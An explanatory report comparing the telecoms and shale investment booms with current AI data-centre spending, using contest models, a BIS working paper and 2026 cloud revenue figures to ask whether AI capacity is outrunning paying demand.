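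Demand also grew too slowly for investors who had borrowed. By Odlyzko's figures, potential capacity had grown 125 times as much as demand by the end of 2001. Even if demand had then doubled every year and nobody had laid another cable, it would have taken seven years to catch up. Over seven years, a debt at 10% interest nearly doubles if the borrower makes no payments. Much of the fibre sat unused for over a decade, and many of the companies that laid it no longer existed by the time it was needed.

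## What went wrong for investors in the shale boom?

Shale investors did badly even though producers could nearly always sell their oil. Producers spent more than they earned for a decade, largely on wells that ran down within a few years, and the extra oil helped halve the oil price. In the telecoms boom of the 1990s, by contrast, much of the fibre that carriers laid sat unused.

### Wells that run down quickly

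Geologists knew for decades that American shale held a lot of oil, but the rock is so dense that the oil can't flow through it to an ordinary well. Companies solved this by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. They drill down to the shale and then sideways along the layer, often for a mile or more. Then they pump in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock. The sand holds the cracks open so that oil can escape.

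US oil output from shale and similar rock rose from 0.5 million barrels a day in 2009 to 4.6 million in May 2015. These figures come from *Wells drilled since start of 2014 provided nearly half of Lower 48* (2016), by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency.

A new shale well produces a lot of oil at first, but its output drops fast. In part of the Permian Basin, the largest American oil region, a typical new well produces about 730 barrels a day in its first full month and 200 by the end of the year, according to the American Petroleum Institute's *Continued investment is needed to maintain or grow Permian production*. A shale well yields around 80% of its lifetime output in its first two years, compared with 10% for a conventional well. The Journal of Petroleum Technology gives typical declines of more than 50% in the first year and another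 30% in the second.

Suppose a driller's wells each average 400 barrels a day in their first year. Each well's output falls by 50% in its second year, 30% in its third and 20% in every later year. The driller starts with 100 wells, which produce 40,000 barrels a day. Just to stay at that level, it has to drill 50 more wells in the second year, 40 in the third, 35 in the fourth and 32 in the fifth.

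Each well costs $10 million, and each barrel brings in $30 after royalties, taxes and running costs. A well earns back its cost in about five years and brings in $14 million over its life. The table shows the driller's fifth year if it holds output steady and if it expands.

| Fifth year | Steady output | 20% growth a year | 40% growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New wells | 32 | 98 | 218 |
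| Output, barrels a day | 40,000 | 83,000 | 154,000 |
| Operating cash flow, $ million | 438 | 908 | 1,683 |
| Capex, $ million | 320 | 980 | 2,180 |
| Free cash flow, $ million | 118 | −72 | −497 |
| Fall in output the next year if drilling stops | 31% | 36% | 39% |

The driller has to spend almost three-quarters of its operating cash flow just to keep output flat. If it increases output by 40% a year, it has to raise nearly $500 million in outside funding in the fifth year, even though every well is profitable. Fast growth also makes the next year's decline in output from existing wells steeper, because more of them are new. Actual shale output grew by roughly 45% a year between 2009 and 2015.

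Output from existing wells also falls quickly nationwide. According to the EIA's *Rapid declines from horizontal wells require more drilling to sustain production* (2025), wells outside Alaska and Hawaii produced 11.0 million barrels of oil a day in December 2023. A year later, the same wells produced 6.7 million, 39% less. Companies brought more than 15,000 new wells into production during 2024, but total output rose by just 0.2 million barrels a day.

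### Why producers spent more than they earned

In 2012 and early 2013, operating cash flow covered only about half of capital spending at 39 onshore producers, according to the EIA's *U.S. oil companies closer to balancing capital investment with operating cash flow* (2016). IEEFA's *Fracking companies’ 2019 performance signals ongoing crisis* (2020) reports a total shortfall of $189 billion at 34 shale producers over the decade to 2019. IEEFA is a research institute that favours a move away from fossil fuels, but the accountancy firm Deloitte reached a similar conclusion, estimating that the US shale industry had burned through $300 billion (CNN, 2020).

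The 34 shale producers' combined free cash flow was negative in every year from 2010 to 2019, as Argus Media noted, because they kept spending more on new wells than their old ones brought in. A young company can have good reasons to spend more than it earns, as Larch Computing did when it bought its extra servers, but shale investors had expected a surplus after a few years of heavy spending.

Executives' bonuses gave them a reason to keep drilling. *Cash bonus targets* (Cacchione and Biracree, 2015) examined how nine large American producers set their executives' cash bonuses for 2014. Growth in output and reserves counted for an average of 25%, more than any other category, while shareholders' returns counted for 8%. At Anadarko Petroleum, growth counted for half. A wider survey by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal found that 87% of 100 leading producers used output growth in setting executives'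 pay. The industry's average return on investment had fallen by more than half between 2002 and 2013.

The targets dated from a time when oil seemed scarce and companies could expect to sell any new oil they found at a good price. Hart Energy describes output growth as the traditional measure of an independent producer's success. But EOG Resources tied only 8% of its bonuses to output growth, and ConocoPhillips tied none.

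Banks made growth easier to finance by lending against oil still in the ground. Azar (2017), in *Reserve Base Lending and the Outlook for Shale Oil and Gas Finance*, explains how these loans work. Engineers estimate how much oil a company will produce from its proven reserves. The bank applies its own price forecast, subtracts costs and discounts the future cash at 9% a year to get a present value. It then lends up to 95–99% of the value of wells already producing, but only 50–60% of the value of undrilled sites. It recalculates the limit twice a year.

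On these terms, each new well in the example above would have a present value of $10.3 million when it started producing. A bank would lend $9.8–10.2 million against it, about what the well cost to drill. A year later, the remaining oil would be worth $6.9 million, and the borrowing limit would fall by more than $3 million. The driller could repay that much from the well's first-year cash, or it could drill another well and keep borrowing.

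Companies also borrowed to buy land. Azar found that during the boom they used bank loans for this more often than for drilling on land they already owned. A buyer would pay with its loan, sell bonds to repay the bank, then draw on the loan again to drill. Charles Beckham, a bankruptcy lawyer, traced the industry's later trouble to 2010 to 2014, when companies borrowed and bid against one another for shale land (Haynes Boone (2020)).

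Low interest rates made the debt look manageable. Azar studied 63 North American producers and found that their debt quadrupled from $50 billion in 2005 to $200 billion in 2015, while their yearly interest rose only from $4 billion to $10 billion. Their average rate fell from about 8% to 5%, and at the old rate they would have owed $16 billion a year in interest. Their earnings before interest, tax and depreciation grew by only 68% between 2005 and 2014.

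### The price falls

Oil had cost around $100 a barrel for four years when the price began to slide in mid-2014. American output had risen by almost 4 million barrels a day since 2009, and economic growth in Asia and Europe was slowing. OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries led by Saudi Arabia, had often cut production to support the price, but in November 2014 it chose to defend its market share instead. The price fell from above $90 in the third quarter of 2014 to about $50 in the fourth, and briefly fell below $30 in early 2016.

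If the oil price fell by $15 a barrel, the driller in the example would get half as much cash from every well, and a well that cost $10 million would bring in only $7 million over its life. The price actually fell by more than $40 within months. Some producers had protected themselves for a limited time by fixing a price in advance for part of their output.

The debt may have made the fall in oil prices worse. *Oil and debt*, a March 2015 BIS article, points out that estimates of oil supply and demand had barely changed since mid-2014, so they could not fully explain such a steep drop. A company with fixed interest payments needs to sell more oil when the price falls, which pushes the price down further. The article found that producers sold more oil in advance, through futures contracts, as the price fell. Its conclusions are tentative because the same pattern could have other causes.

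Output fell much less than drilling. In the main shale regions, the number of drilling rigs fell by 64% between October 2014 and December 2015, while production was only 8% below its peak, according to the EIA. Companies drilled their best sites and learned to get more oil from each well. By Azar's figures, the average break-even price for a new shale well dropped from $80 a barrel in 2013 to $35 in 2016. This allowed many producers to survive but also kept oil prices low.

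Producers still owed the same debts after the oil price fell. The EIA's *Debt service uses a rising share of U.S. onshore oil producers' operating* (2015) reports that debt repayments took 83% of onshore producers' operating cash flow in the year to June 2015. The yield on risky energy companies' bonds rose from 5% in September 2014 to 15% in December and 25% in January 2016, which shut most small producers out of the bond market. Banks were more patient, partly because they had based their loans on oil prices below the market's. Some borrowers took advantage of this by drawing everything left on their credit lines and filing for bankruptcy within days.

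Haynes and Boone, a Texas law firm, counted the bankruptcies of North American oil and gas producers. The table combines its counts with the approximate price of American crude oil, mostly from S&P Global's *North America posts 45 upstream bankruptcies in 2020* (2020).

| Year | Producer bankruptcies | Oil price, $ a barrel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 44 | Around 50 |
| 2016 | 70 | Below 30 at the lowest |
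| 2017 | 24 | Around 50 |
| 2018 | 28 | Rose above 70 |
| 2019 | 42 | 50–60 |
| 2020 (to mid-December) | 45 | Briefly below zero, then around 40 |

The worst year for bankruptcies came more than a year after the price collapsed, because many companies could keep operating until their cash ran out. Bankruptcy usually changed who owned the wells or what the company owed, but the wells kept producing, so a company's failure did little to help its lower-cost rivals.

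Producers started spending again as soon as the oil price recovered. The EIA's *U.S. oil producers increased investment in fourth quarter of 2016* (2017) shows that capital spending at 44 onshore producers rose 72% from a year earlier. Oil passed $70 in 2018, yet 22 of 29 leading independent producers still spent more on drilling and shareholder payments than they took in that year, according to a Reuters analysis carried by Hart Energy. Their shares fell while the wider stock market rose.

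### The second crash and the shift to payouts

The pandemic cut demand for oil so sharply that in April 2020 the American price briefly fell to about minus $40 a barrel, meaning sellers paid buyers to take oil away. Deloitte (2020) estimated that nearly a third of shale operators were technically insolvent at $35 a barrel and half at $20. Deloitte's *2021 oil and gas industry outlook* reported that banks cut some companies' borrowing limits by up to 50%. Chesapeake Energy, a pioneer of the boom, filed for bankruptcy in June. Fewer producers went bankrupt than in 2016, but the oil companies that did, together with firms that supplied services to drillers, owed over $98 billion, compared with $70.3 billion in the previous bust, according to Haynes Boone.

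Deloitte's totals for the shale industry since 2010, as reported by Argus Media, are a $300 billion cash shortfall, more than $450 billion of invested capital written off and over 190 bankruptcies. The two dollar amounts overlap because companies used borrowed cash to buy assets that they later wrote off. Deloitte also warned in 2020 of up to $300 billion in further write-downs.

According to IEEFA, 30 shale producers cut capital spending by $20.6 billion in 2020 and ended the year with free cash flow of $1.8 billion, their first full year of positive free cash flow since the boom began.

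When prices recovered this time, the listed companies held back on spending. In the last quarter of 2021, 42 American producers put $15 billion of their $27.5 billion in operating cash flow into capital expenditures, according to the EIA's *U.S. oil producers increased capital expenditures and cash from operations* (2022). That was about 55%, compared with about 200% for onshore producers a decade earlier. Independent producers' dividends and share buybacks then tripled, from $19.0 billion in 2021 to $58.8 billion in 2022 (EY, 2023). Boards had also changed how they paid executives. By 2021, only 47% of the 64 producers that Alvarez & Marsal surveyed rewarded chief executives for output growth, and more had added targets for cash flow and spending (S&P Global, 2021).

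### Who gained

US oil production rose from 5.4 million barrels a day in 2009 to about 13.6 million in 2025, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Cautious outlook constrains budget growth for US shale in 2026*. Even people in the industry underestimated how far output would recover after the 2020 crash. EOG's chief executive at the time, Bill Thomas, doubted that it would ever return to its pre-pandemic level of 12.8 million.

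Cheaper oil moved money from producers to buyers. American wells produced 9.4 million barrels a day in 2015. At that rate, a price drop of $40 a barrel is worth $137 billion a year to refiners, airlines, drivers and other buyers. That is almost half of the shale industry's cash shortfall for the whole decade, although shale was only one cause of the drop. Buyers also saved on oil from other countries.

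Axios' *The 2010s oil bust could tell us AI's future* (2025) quotes Henry Gladwyn of the investment firm OMERS Ventures, who wrote that the shale boom "succeeded so completely that it reshaped the global energy order" yet ruined many of its investors. Investors had paid for most of the wells, but competition passed much of the benefit to customers, who got more oil at a lower price.

### Currie's comparison with AI

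In November 2025, Jeff Currie of the investment firm Carlyle argued that Big Tech's AI spending resembled the early shale boom (Wethe, 2025, *AI spending boom mirrors early shale-era 'growth at all costs'*). At the peak, the energy industry's capital spending reached 110–120% of its cash flow, and the crash that followed erased $2.6 trillion of shareholders' wealth. Currie said technology companies were approaching similar levels of spending, which "should raise a lot of questions".

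Official data give Currie's percentage some support. The EIA's *As cash flow flattens, major energy companies increase debt, sell assets* (2014) added up the accounts of 127 oil and gas companies worldwide for the year to March 2014. They had $568 billion of operating cash flow and spent $677 billion, or 119% of that cash flow. But the spending included share buybacks, so capex alone was lower. American onshore producers were far more stretched than Currie's industry-wide figure suggests, at about 200% in 2012. The $2.6 trillion must cover much more than shale, since it is almost six times what Deloitte says shale companies wrote off.

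The AI companies have moved closer to Currie's range since he wrote. Their combined capex rose above their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, a ratio close to that of the whole energy industry in 2014 but well below that of the shale drillers.

Shale producers counted on oil staying at $100 a barrel, and Currie also saw that confidence in forecasts that computing would settle at $1–2 an hour, presumably for one GPU. An investment could be profitable at one end of that range and lose money at the other. A $40,000 GPU rented out every hour for six years would earn $105,000 at $2 an hour and $53,000 at $1. After the cost of the chip, the lower figure would leave only $13,000 for six years of electricity, the building, the network and everything else. The newest chips rent for more, but a drop from $2 to $1 would be the same percentage fall as oil's in late 2014.

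Shale and cloud companies both have to keep buying equipment to stay in business, but their assets lose value differently. A well runs out of oil, while a GPU can usually do as much work in its fifth year as in its first and loses value mainly because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. If shale companies stopped drilling, output would fall by more than a third within a year, and a glut would soon clear. Servers have six-year lives, so if cloud companies stopped buying them, most of their capacity would still be on the market a year later. Too many servers could therefore depress prices for longer than too many wells, though not for as long as unused fibre did.

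Oil of a given grade sells for much the same price whoever produced it. One shale driller could not raise the world price by drilling less, so it gained little by holding back. Computing is less uniform. A customer may need a particular chip, data centre location or level of security, and moving stored data and software to another provider takes time and money. Google and Meta also use many of their servers for their own search and advertising businesses, which don't charge for computing by the hour. Currie's comparison is a much better fit for companies that mainly rent out plain computing power.

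The AI market also has far fewer large suppliers than shale did. Currie noted that people talk of monopoly in AI, which nobody would have done in shale. If a handful of companies control most of the supply, each has more to lose from flooding the market, so prices might hold up better. But the same companies are also racing for land and power, which Currie likened to the shale companies' "race for positioning", in which fear of missing the best sites drove up what everyone paid.

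Currie and Gladwyn both compare China to Saudi Arabia, as a cheap supplier that could bring the price down. But Saudi Arabia could ship its oil almost anywhere, while Western governments can keep Chinese computing services out of sensitive work. Gladwyn expects American and allied rules on security, procurement and carbon emissions to hold the Western market together. A cheap Chinese model would also affect companies differently from cheap Chinese computing power, because customers could run it on American servers. That would take sales from rival AI developers but could bring the servers' owners more business.

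Axios also points out that demand for oil is well understood and grows slowly. Demand for AI is growing much faster, so it could absorb surplus capacity sooner. But internet traffic doubled every year during the telecoms boom, and the carriers' investors still lost most of their money.

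## How often do investment booms end in overbuilding, and why?

The telecoms and shale booms are well known largely because they ended badly, so they can't show how often booms end that way. In one sample covering three centuries, three in four booms that needed heavy construction ended in a bust. That rate is uncertain because it depends on how researchers define a boom and a bust. Economists can say more about why firms overbuild. When companies compete for a market that only a few of them can win, each may have good reason to keep spending even if the market can't repay them all.

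### Three busts in four

William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies and identified about 200 booms that required a physical buildout, such as British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, as Warren and Gildea (2026) report in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

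Booms are easiest to notice after they collapse, which can make the measured bust rate too high. A rate of three-quarters on a list of 200 means 150 busts. If the list left out 100 industries that built quickly and then settled down without a crash, the true rate would be 150 in 300, or half. The measured rate could also be too low, because a technology that failed before its makers sold shares to the public has no share price to measure.

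The booms also weren't independent. Makers of cars, radios and electrical equipment all lost most of their market value after 1929, so one crash could add several busts to the count. With 200 independent booms, the margin of error on a 75% rate would be about six percentage points either way. If the 200 booms fell into about 20 groups, and the booms in each group rose and fell together, the margin would be about 19 points.

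Gildea's rate is better evidence about the risk to shareholders than about how often companies build too much, because share prices can fall without overbuilding. Shares can halve, for example, because investors paid too much for a company whose factories are busy and profitable. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, Wang and Chen (2026) define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash can't justify, and point out that a technology can transform the economy and still attract too much capital. They also cite models in which the shares of innovative firms soar and then fall simply because investors are learning how valuable the technology is.

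Shareholders can't infer their expected return from the record of past busts. Nobody knows when the peak will come, and someone who bought early in a boom may still be ahead after the bust. Wang and Chen cite a 2019 study by Greenwood and colleagues, which found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower the average return. For example, if three of four equal investments lost 58%, investors would still break even overall if the fourth gained 174%.

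Warren and Gildea say AI shares two traits with past busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for part of the construction. These traits are a warning only if they were less common in booms that ended well. Suppose 80% of the busts had a trait, but only 40% of the booms that ended well did. Finding that trait in AI would raise the chance of a bust from 75% to 86%. If 80% of both groups had it, the chance would stay at 75%. Warren and Gildea also point to a difference in AI's favour, which is that companies in past busts built before they had paying customers, while AI companies so far have not.

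### Growth after a boom

Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS measured what happened to the whole economy after six earlier investment booms.

| Boom | Years |
| --- | --- |
| US oil | 1974–81 |
| Japanese commercial property | 1984–91 |
| US information technology | 1994–2000 |
| US oil, including shale | 2003–14 |
| Canadian oil and minerals | 2004–12 |
| Australian mining | 2005–12 |

In the year after a boom ended, GDP growth was on average more than one percentage point lower than during the boom. The largest drop followed the American technology boom, although that boom was small relative to the economy. Aldasoro and colleagues found little evidence that growth had risen over the five years after each boom.

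Part of this slowdown would happen without any overbuilding. By one estimate, spending on data centres and on factories for chips and other IT equipment added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth over the three years after 2022, before subtracting imports. Suppose the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year, making total growth 2.4%. If AI investment levels off, growth returns to 2% even if every data centre is profitable. If AI investment falls from 1% of GDP to 0.5% within a year, growth drops to 1.5%. Growth in the following years also looks weak compared with the boom years because the spending itself raised growth during the boom.

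Six cases are too few to separate the effects of a boom's end from those of other events at the time. The American oil boom of the 1970s ended as the Federal Reserve was pushing interest rates to record levels, and Japan's property boom ended along with a stock market crash. These episodes show that the end of a boom is a dangerous time for an economy, but not that overbuilding caused all the damage.

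### Does heavy spending lead to growth?

Verdad Advisers used its 30 years of sector data to study what normally follows heavy spending, rather than focusing on famous booms. It ran regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another, to test whether a capex-to-revenue ratio that was high by a sector's own standards predicted growth in its assets, revenue or profit over the next 12 months. The strongest result was that higher capex predicted faster asset growth.

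That result is close to true by definition. Larch Computing's assets grew by $60 million on the day it bought its extra servers, whatever its customers did afterwards. Rising assets can even be a bad sign. If a company's assets grow by 50% and its profit by only 10%, it earns about 27% less on each dollar of assets.

The 12-month test is also too short to capture most of the revenue from some investments, though it will often capture their cost, because a data centre can take more than a year to build and fill. The sample contains fewer separate cases than observations, because 12-month periods starting in neighbouring quarters overlap by nine months, and most sectors have had only one or two big investment cycles in 30 years.

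### The "rule of 25"

In late August 2026, Barron's argued that the AI boom would end badly, but not for years, in an article republished in Chinese as *250年历史复盘* (2026). By its "rule of 25", the American economy can absorb spending on a transformative technology equal to about 25% of GDP before a crash. The railways had cost $2.5 billion by the crash of 1873, in an economy producing about $10 billion a year. In the late 1990s, companies spent about $1.5 trillion on internet infrastructure in an economy that Barron's put at $6 trillion. The article says the industrial and electrical boom of the 1920s followed the same pattern, but gives no figures for it.

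The internet case doesn't fit. American GDP was about $6 trillion in 1990, but it grew from $7.6 trillion in 1995 to more than $10 trillion in 2000, so $1.5 trillion was between 15% and 20% of GDP in any year of the boom. The $1.5 trillion total is also uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for telecoms alone average 1.10% of GDP over the eight years to 2003, which adds up to only about 9% of one year's GDP.

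The rule also compares several years of spending with one year of output, so any industry that invests steadily will eventually reach 25%. Housing investment was above 4% of GDP even before the boom of the 2000s, enough to pass the threshold about every six years without a crash. A company that replaces its AI servers after six years would have to count the same capacity twice.

Britain's railway mania shows that share prices can start falling well before spending reaches the threshold. According to the Croatian news site Advance, railway investment peaked at roughly 7% of Britain's national income, and railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845 before ending the decade about 65% below their peak. Even if investment had run at its peak rate in all three years from 1843 to 1845, it would have totaled only 21% of a year's income, so an investor following the rule in 1845 would have kept buying.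 Barron's based its rule only on American history, but nothing in the argument is specific to the United States.

Three cases would be too few even if the figures were right. If AI's breaking point follows the same distribution as the other three, each of the four is equally likely to be the lowest, so AI has a one-in-four chance of crashing at a lower level than any of the others. Barron's also chose its cases because they ended in crashes, so the sample can't show how many technologies passed 25% without crashing.

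Small changes to the rule move the predicted crash by years. Barron's counts about $1.15 trillion of AI spending since early 2024, including $500 billion on chips and $350 billion on power infrastructure. Liaquat Ahamed, a historian of finance writing in Fortune (2026), cites projections of $800 billion to $1 trillion a year for the next few years. At $1 trillion a year, cumulative AI spending would reach 25% of today's GDP, or about $8 trillion, in mid-2033. It would reach 15%, the low end for the internet boom, by the spring of 2030. GDP growth would delay both dates.

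Earlier booms usually ended for a more specific reason than the level of spending. Tavis McCourt, a Raymond James strategist quoted in Barron's, thinks a boom needs an outside shock to end it, such as a rise in interest rates. In the American railway boom, according to EconoFact, companies borrowed heavily until they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy. Many went bankrupt, and one of New York's biggest banks failed with them.

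### A race for one prize

A textbook contest model gives the simplest explanation of why companies with clever managers and good data build too much. In the model, several equal firms compete for one prize. The more a firm spends, the better its chance of winning, but the losers don't get their money back.

Call the prize *V* and the number of firms *n*. One firm spends *x*, and its rivals together spend *Y*. Its chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so its expected profit is

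*V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*

An extra dollar of spending raises the value of its chance by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)². The firm should keep spending until that gain has shrunk to exactly one dollar:

*VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1

All the firms are alike, so they all spend the same amount. The rivals' total is then *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, and everyone's total is *nx*. Putting these into the equation gives

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

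Multiplying by *n* gives the total for all the firms, *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

If five firms compete for a prize of $1 trillion, each spends $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion. The winner makes a profit of $840 billion, and the other four lose $160 billion each. Each firm's expected profit is $40 billion.

| Number of firms | Each firm spends, $ billion | Total spending, $ billion | Expected profit per firm, $ billion |
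| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 3 | 222 | 667 | 111 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

All five firms would do better if each spent half as much, or $80 billion. Each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected profit would rise from $40 billion to $120 billion. But if the other four did this, the fifth could raise its expected profit to $189 billion by spending $246 billion. The others know this, so restraint doesn't last without a binding agreement, which competition law would normally forbid.

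In this model, the firms are rational and don't expect to lose money as a group, but racing leaves them little room for error. Five firms together spend 80% of the prize they expect, so they lose money overall if the prize turns out more than 20% smaller. With two firms, it would have to be more than 50% smaller. Twenty carriers served Chicago during the telecoms boom, and in a contest among twenty equal firms, a shortfall of just over 5% is enough to cause an overall loss.

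### The BIS model

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper published in July, extends the idea to AI. In its model, firms compete for a few dominant positions. They have to commit money before they know how productive the technology will be, and committing early gives them a head start. They can fund the investment partly with debt and partly through circular stakes, in which a cloud company buys shares in an AI developer that promises to buy its computing power.

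If AI earns less than the firms hoped when they invested, those with debts may have to sell equipment. AI hardware is specialised, so the most likely buyers are other AI companies with the same problem. Suppose five firms each owe lenders $10 billion and have only servers to sell. If servers sell for half of what they cost, the firms must together sell servers that cost $100 billion. If these sales push the price down to a quarter of cost, they must sell servers that cost $200 billion. Economists call this a fire sale, and the losses grow with the amount of debt.

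Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's numbers using company accounts and disclosed deals. Under cautious assumptions, the firms in the model invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. If demand is less elastic, meaning customers don't buy much more when the price falls, they invest about three times the best amount. Applied to the $810–835 billion the five companies plan to spend in 2026, the first estimate would mean they spend about $275 billion too much, and the second about $550 billion. These dollar amounts are only a rough illustration, because the paper models the whole AI sector, not one year of five companies' budgets.

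The value of extra capacity depends on demand. Suppose the industry adds 50% more computing power and cuts prices until it has sold all of it. If each 1% price cut raises unit sales by about 2%, prices have to fall by 18% and total revenue rises by 22%. If each cut raises unit sales by only about 0.5%, prices have to fall by 56% and revenue drops by a third. In the second case, a firm may still gain from adding capacity, but mostly by taking customers from its rivals.

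In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. The textbook contest shows the simplest reason. If five firms expect a prize of $1 trillion, they spend $800 billion, and if the prize is only $500 billion, they lose $300 billion between them. If they had expected $2 trillion, they would have spent $1.6 trillion and lost $1.1 trillion on the same $500 billion prize. Rungcharoenkitkul's model adds debt and fire sales, which make the losses larger still. Debt and circular stakes also make a bust more likely, because they let firms commit more money sooner. One firm's failure can then spread to others through the stakes and contracts that connect them, especially if those connections run through a few firms.

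Aldasoro and colleagues' six booms provide little evidence that larger booms simply do more damage. The worst slowdown followed one of the smaller booms, while the Japanese and Australian booms were several times as large relative to their economies. This is consistent with the model, which is about losses within an industry and compares booms that are otherwise alike. But it suggests that other factors, such as how far the stock market falls, can matter more to the wider economy than the size of the boom.

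BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual report, uses the same model to compare two outcomes for 2025 to 2030. In one, AI earns all the revenue that firms expect. In the other, its productivity is 50% lower, some partnerships break up and indebted firms sell assets cheaply. The more the firms invest, the less the industry has left after capex and debt payments, and in the bad outcome it can have a shortfall. The chart covers total investment of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. The five companies will have spent about $1.3 trillion by the end of 2026 if they keep to their plans. Adding four years at the rate Ahamed cites, which also includes AI developers and start-ups, brings the total to $4.5–5.3 trillion, at or above the top of the chart's range, where the risk is greatest.

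The BIS also thinks shortages may make overbuilding worse. Electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment are scarce, so companies sign long contracts to secure future supplies. They are still bound by these contracts if demand falls short. Current shortages are therefore weak evidence against a later glut.

### What the model assumes

Firms that race for a fixed prize always spend more than is good for them as a group. *The AI investment race* assumes, without testing, that AI companies are in such a race, and estimates how much they are overinvesting as a result.

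The most important assumption is that only a few firms will win. The paper cites a 1996 article by Clark and Riis on contests with several winners. In their version, the winners are drawn one at a time, and each remaining firm's chance in every draw equals its share of the remaining firms' spending. The table shows the result for five firms if the $1 trillion is split equally among the winners.

| Number of winners | Each winner's prize, $ billion | Total spending, $ billion |
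| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 2 | 500 | 675 |
| 3 | 333 | 522 |
| 4 | 250 | 321 |
| 5 | 200 | 0 |

The pressure to overspend is much weaker if most of the firms can succeed. Cloud computing has so far been closer to the middle of this table than the top, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all built large cloud businesses. AI could be different if the best model attracts most customers, or if AI systems help develop their successors and an early lead keeps growing. It could also have no lasting winners if rivals quickly copy each advance, and the firms would then be racing for a smaller prize than they think.

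Spending must also determine who wins the race. If better algorithms or access to customers matter more than the number of chips, an extra data centre gives a firm less of an advantage, and a firm that understands this will build fewer. The equipment must be hard to reuse as well. A server that trains AI models can also run them for another company's customers, which would limit the losses in a fire sale unless every company had too many servers at once.

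Economists have long known that an opposing effect can lead companies to invest less than society would want. A company that develops a new technology usually captures only part of its value, while customers and imitators get the rest. Oil buyers, for example, gained from shale. Whether companies build too much or too little for society depends on which effect is stronger, but investors can lose money either way.

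### The fear of falling behind

Executives often reply that building too little is the bigger risk. R&D World describes each chief executive as choosing between investing aggressively now and waiting for clearer returns. A company that holds back while its rivals invest can fall behind in capacity, staff and customers. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) calls heavy investment the dominant choice for any large firm, so the boom is not necessarily irrational.

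The contest model supports much of this argument. Suppose each of the five firms also has an existing business, such as a search engine, worth $250 billion, and will lose it unless it wins the race. Winning is then worth $1.25 trillion more than losing, so each firm spends $200 billion, for a total of $1 trillion. Each has a one-in-five chance of gaining $1 trillion and a four-in-five chance of losing $250 billion. These average out to zero, so each firm expects to end up worse off by the $200 billion it spends than if the race had never begun. Each still races because a firm that spends nothing is certain to lose $250 billion.

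So a company can be right to fear underinvesting while the industry overbuilds. The reply supports the executives' judgement, but shareholders who own all five companies would still expect to lose $1 trillion in this example.

But Goswami's word "dominant" is too strong. In game theory, a dominant choice is the best one whatever rivals do. In the example, a firm's best choice depends on how much the others spend, and once they spend a combined $1.25 trillion, it does better by staying out. The fear of falling behind therefore justifies only a limited amount of spending.

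Waiting also has value when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a firm can invest $160 billion now, with equal chances of getting back $300 billion or $60 billion. Its average profit would be $20 billion. If it could wait a year and learn which outcome was coming, it would invest only in the good case, and its average profit would rise to $70 billion. Investing now is better only if waiting would reduce the $300 billion return by more than $100 billion. A company could easily believe this if it expects a few early leaders to take most of the market, but it has much more reason to wait if it expects several suppliers to share the market.

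## Is AI capacity running ahead of paying demand?

So far, paying demand has kept up with AI capacity. The largest cloud companies can rent out new capacity about as fast as they install it, and their sales growth sped up through 2026. But they will need much more revenue to pay for the data centres they have already committed to. Much of that revenue is supposed to come from two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI spends more than twice what it takes in.

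Warren and Gildea's test is whether companies built capacity before customers were paying for it. Telecoms carriers did, so they failed the test. Shale drillers had buyers and still lost money, so it also matters whether customers pay enough to cover the cost.

### Cloud sales sped up during 2026

Cloud revenue is the most direct evidence of paying demand, because it comes from outside customers.

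| Growth in revenue from a year earlier, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud | 63% | 82% | 103% |
| Microsoft Azure | 40% | 32% (wider cloud segment) | 48% |
| AWS | 28% | More than 28% | 39% |

The first-quarter rates come from ITPro's *Big tech earnings*. For the third quarter, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) also cites a Synergy Research Group estimate that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure across the whole market, 55% more than a year earlier. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS's second-quarter growth was already its fastest in 18 quarters, so AWS did not need an easy comparison to speed up.

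The companies say they could have sold more computing capacity. In April, Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts that the company was "compute constrained" and that its cloud revenue "would have been higher if we were able to meet the demand". In July, he said Alphabet was still short of capacity (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) notes that Amazon reported in October that customers were taking capacity almost as fast as it could install it.

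A shortage of computing power is weaker evidence of paying demand than sales are, because the companies also use the computing themselves. Pichai said Alphabet first plans for the computing its researchers need to train new models, then for Search, YouTube and the cloud business. If the researchers used less, Google Cloud would have more to rent out.

Google Cloud's 103% growth also overstates the growth in its recurring revenue. Alphabet has begun selling systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, for customers to install in their own data centres. A sale counts as revenue once, while a rented chip brings in money every month. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, calling these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth. He described growth without them only as "very, very strong".

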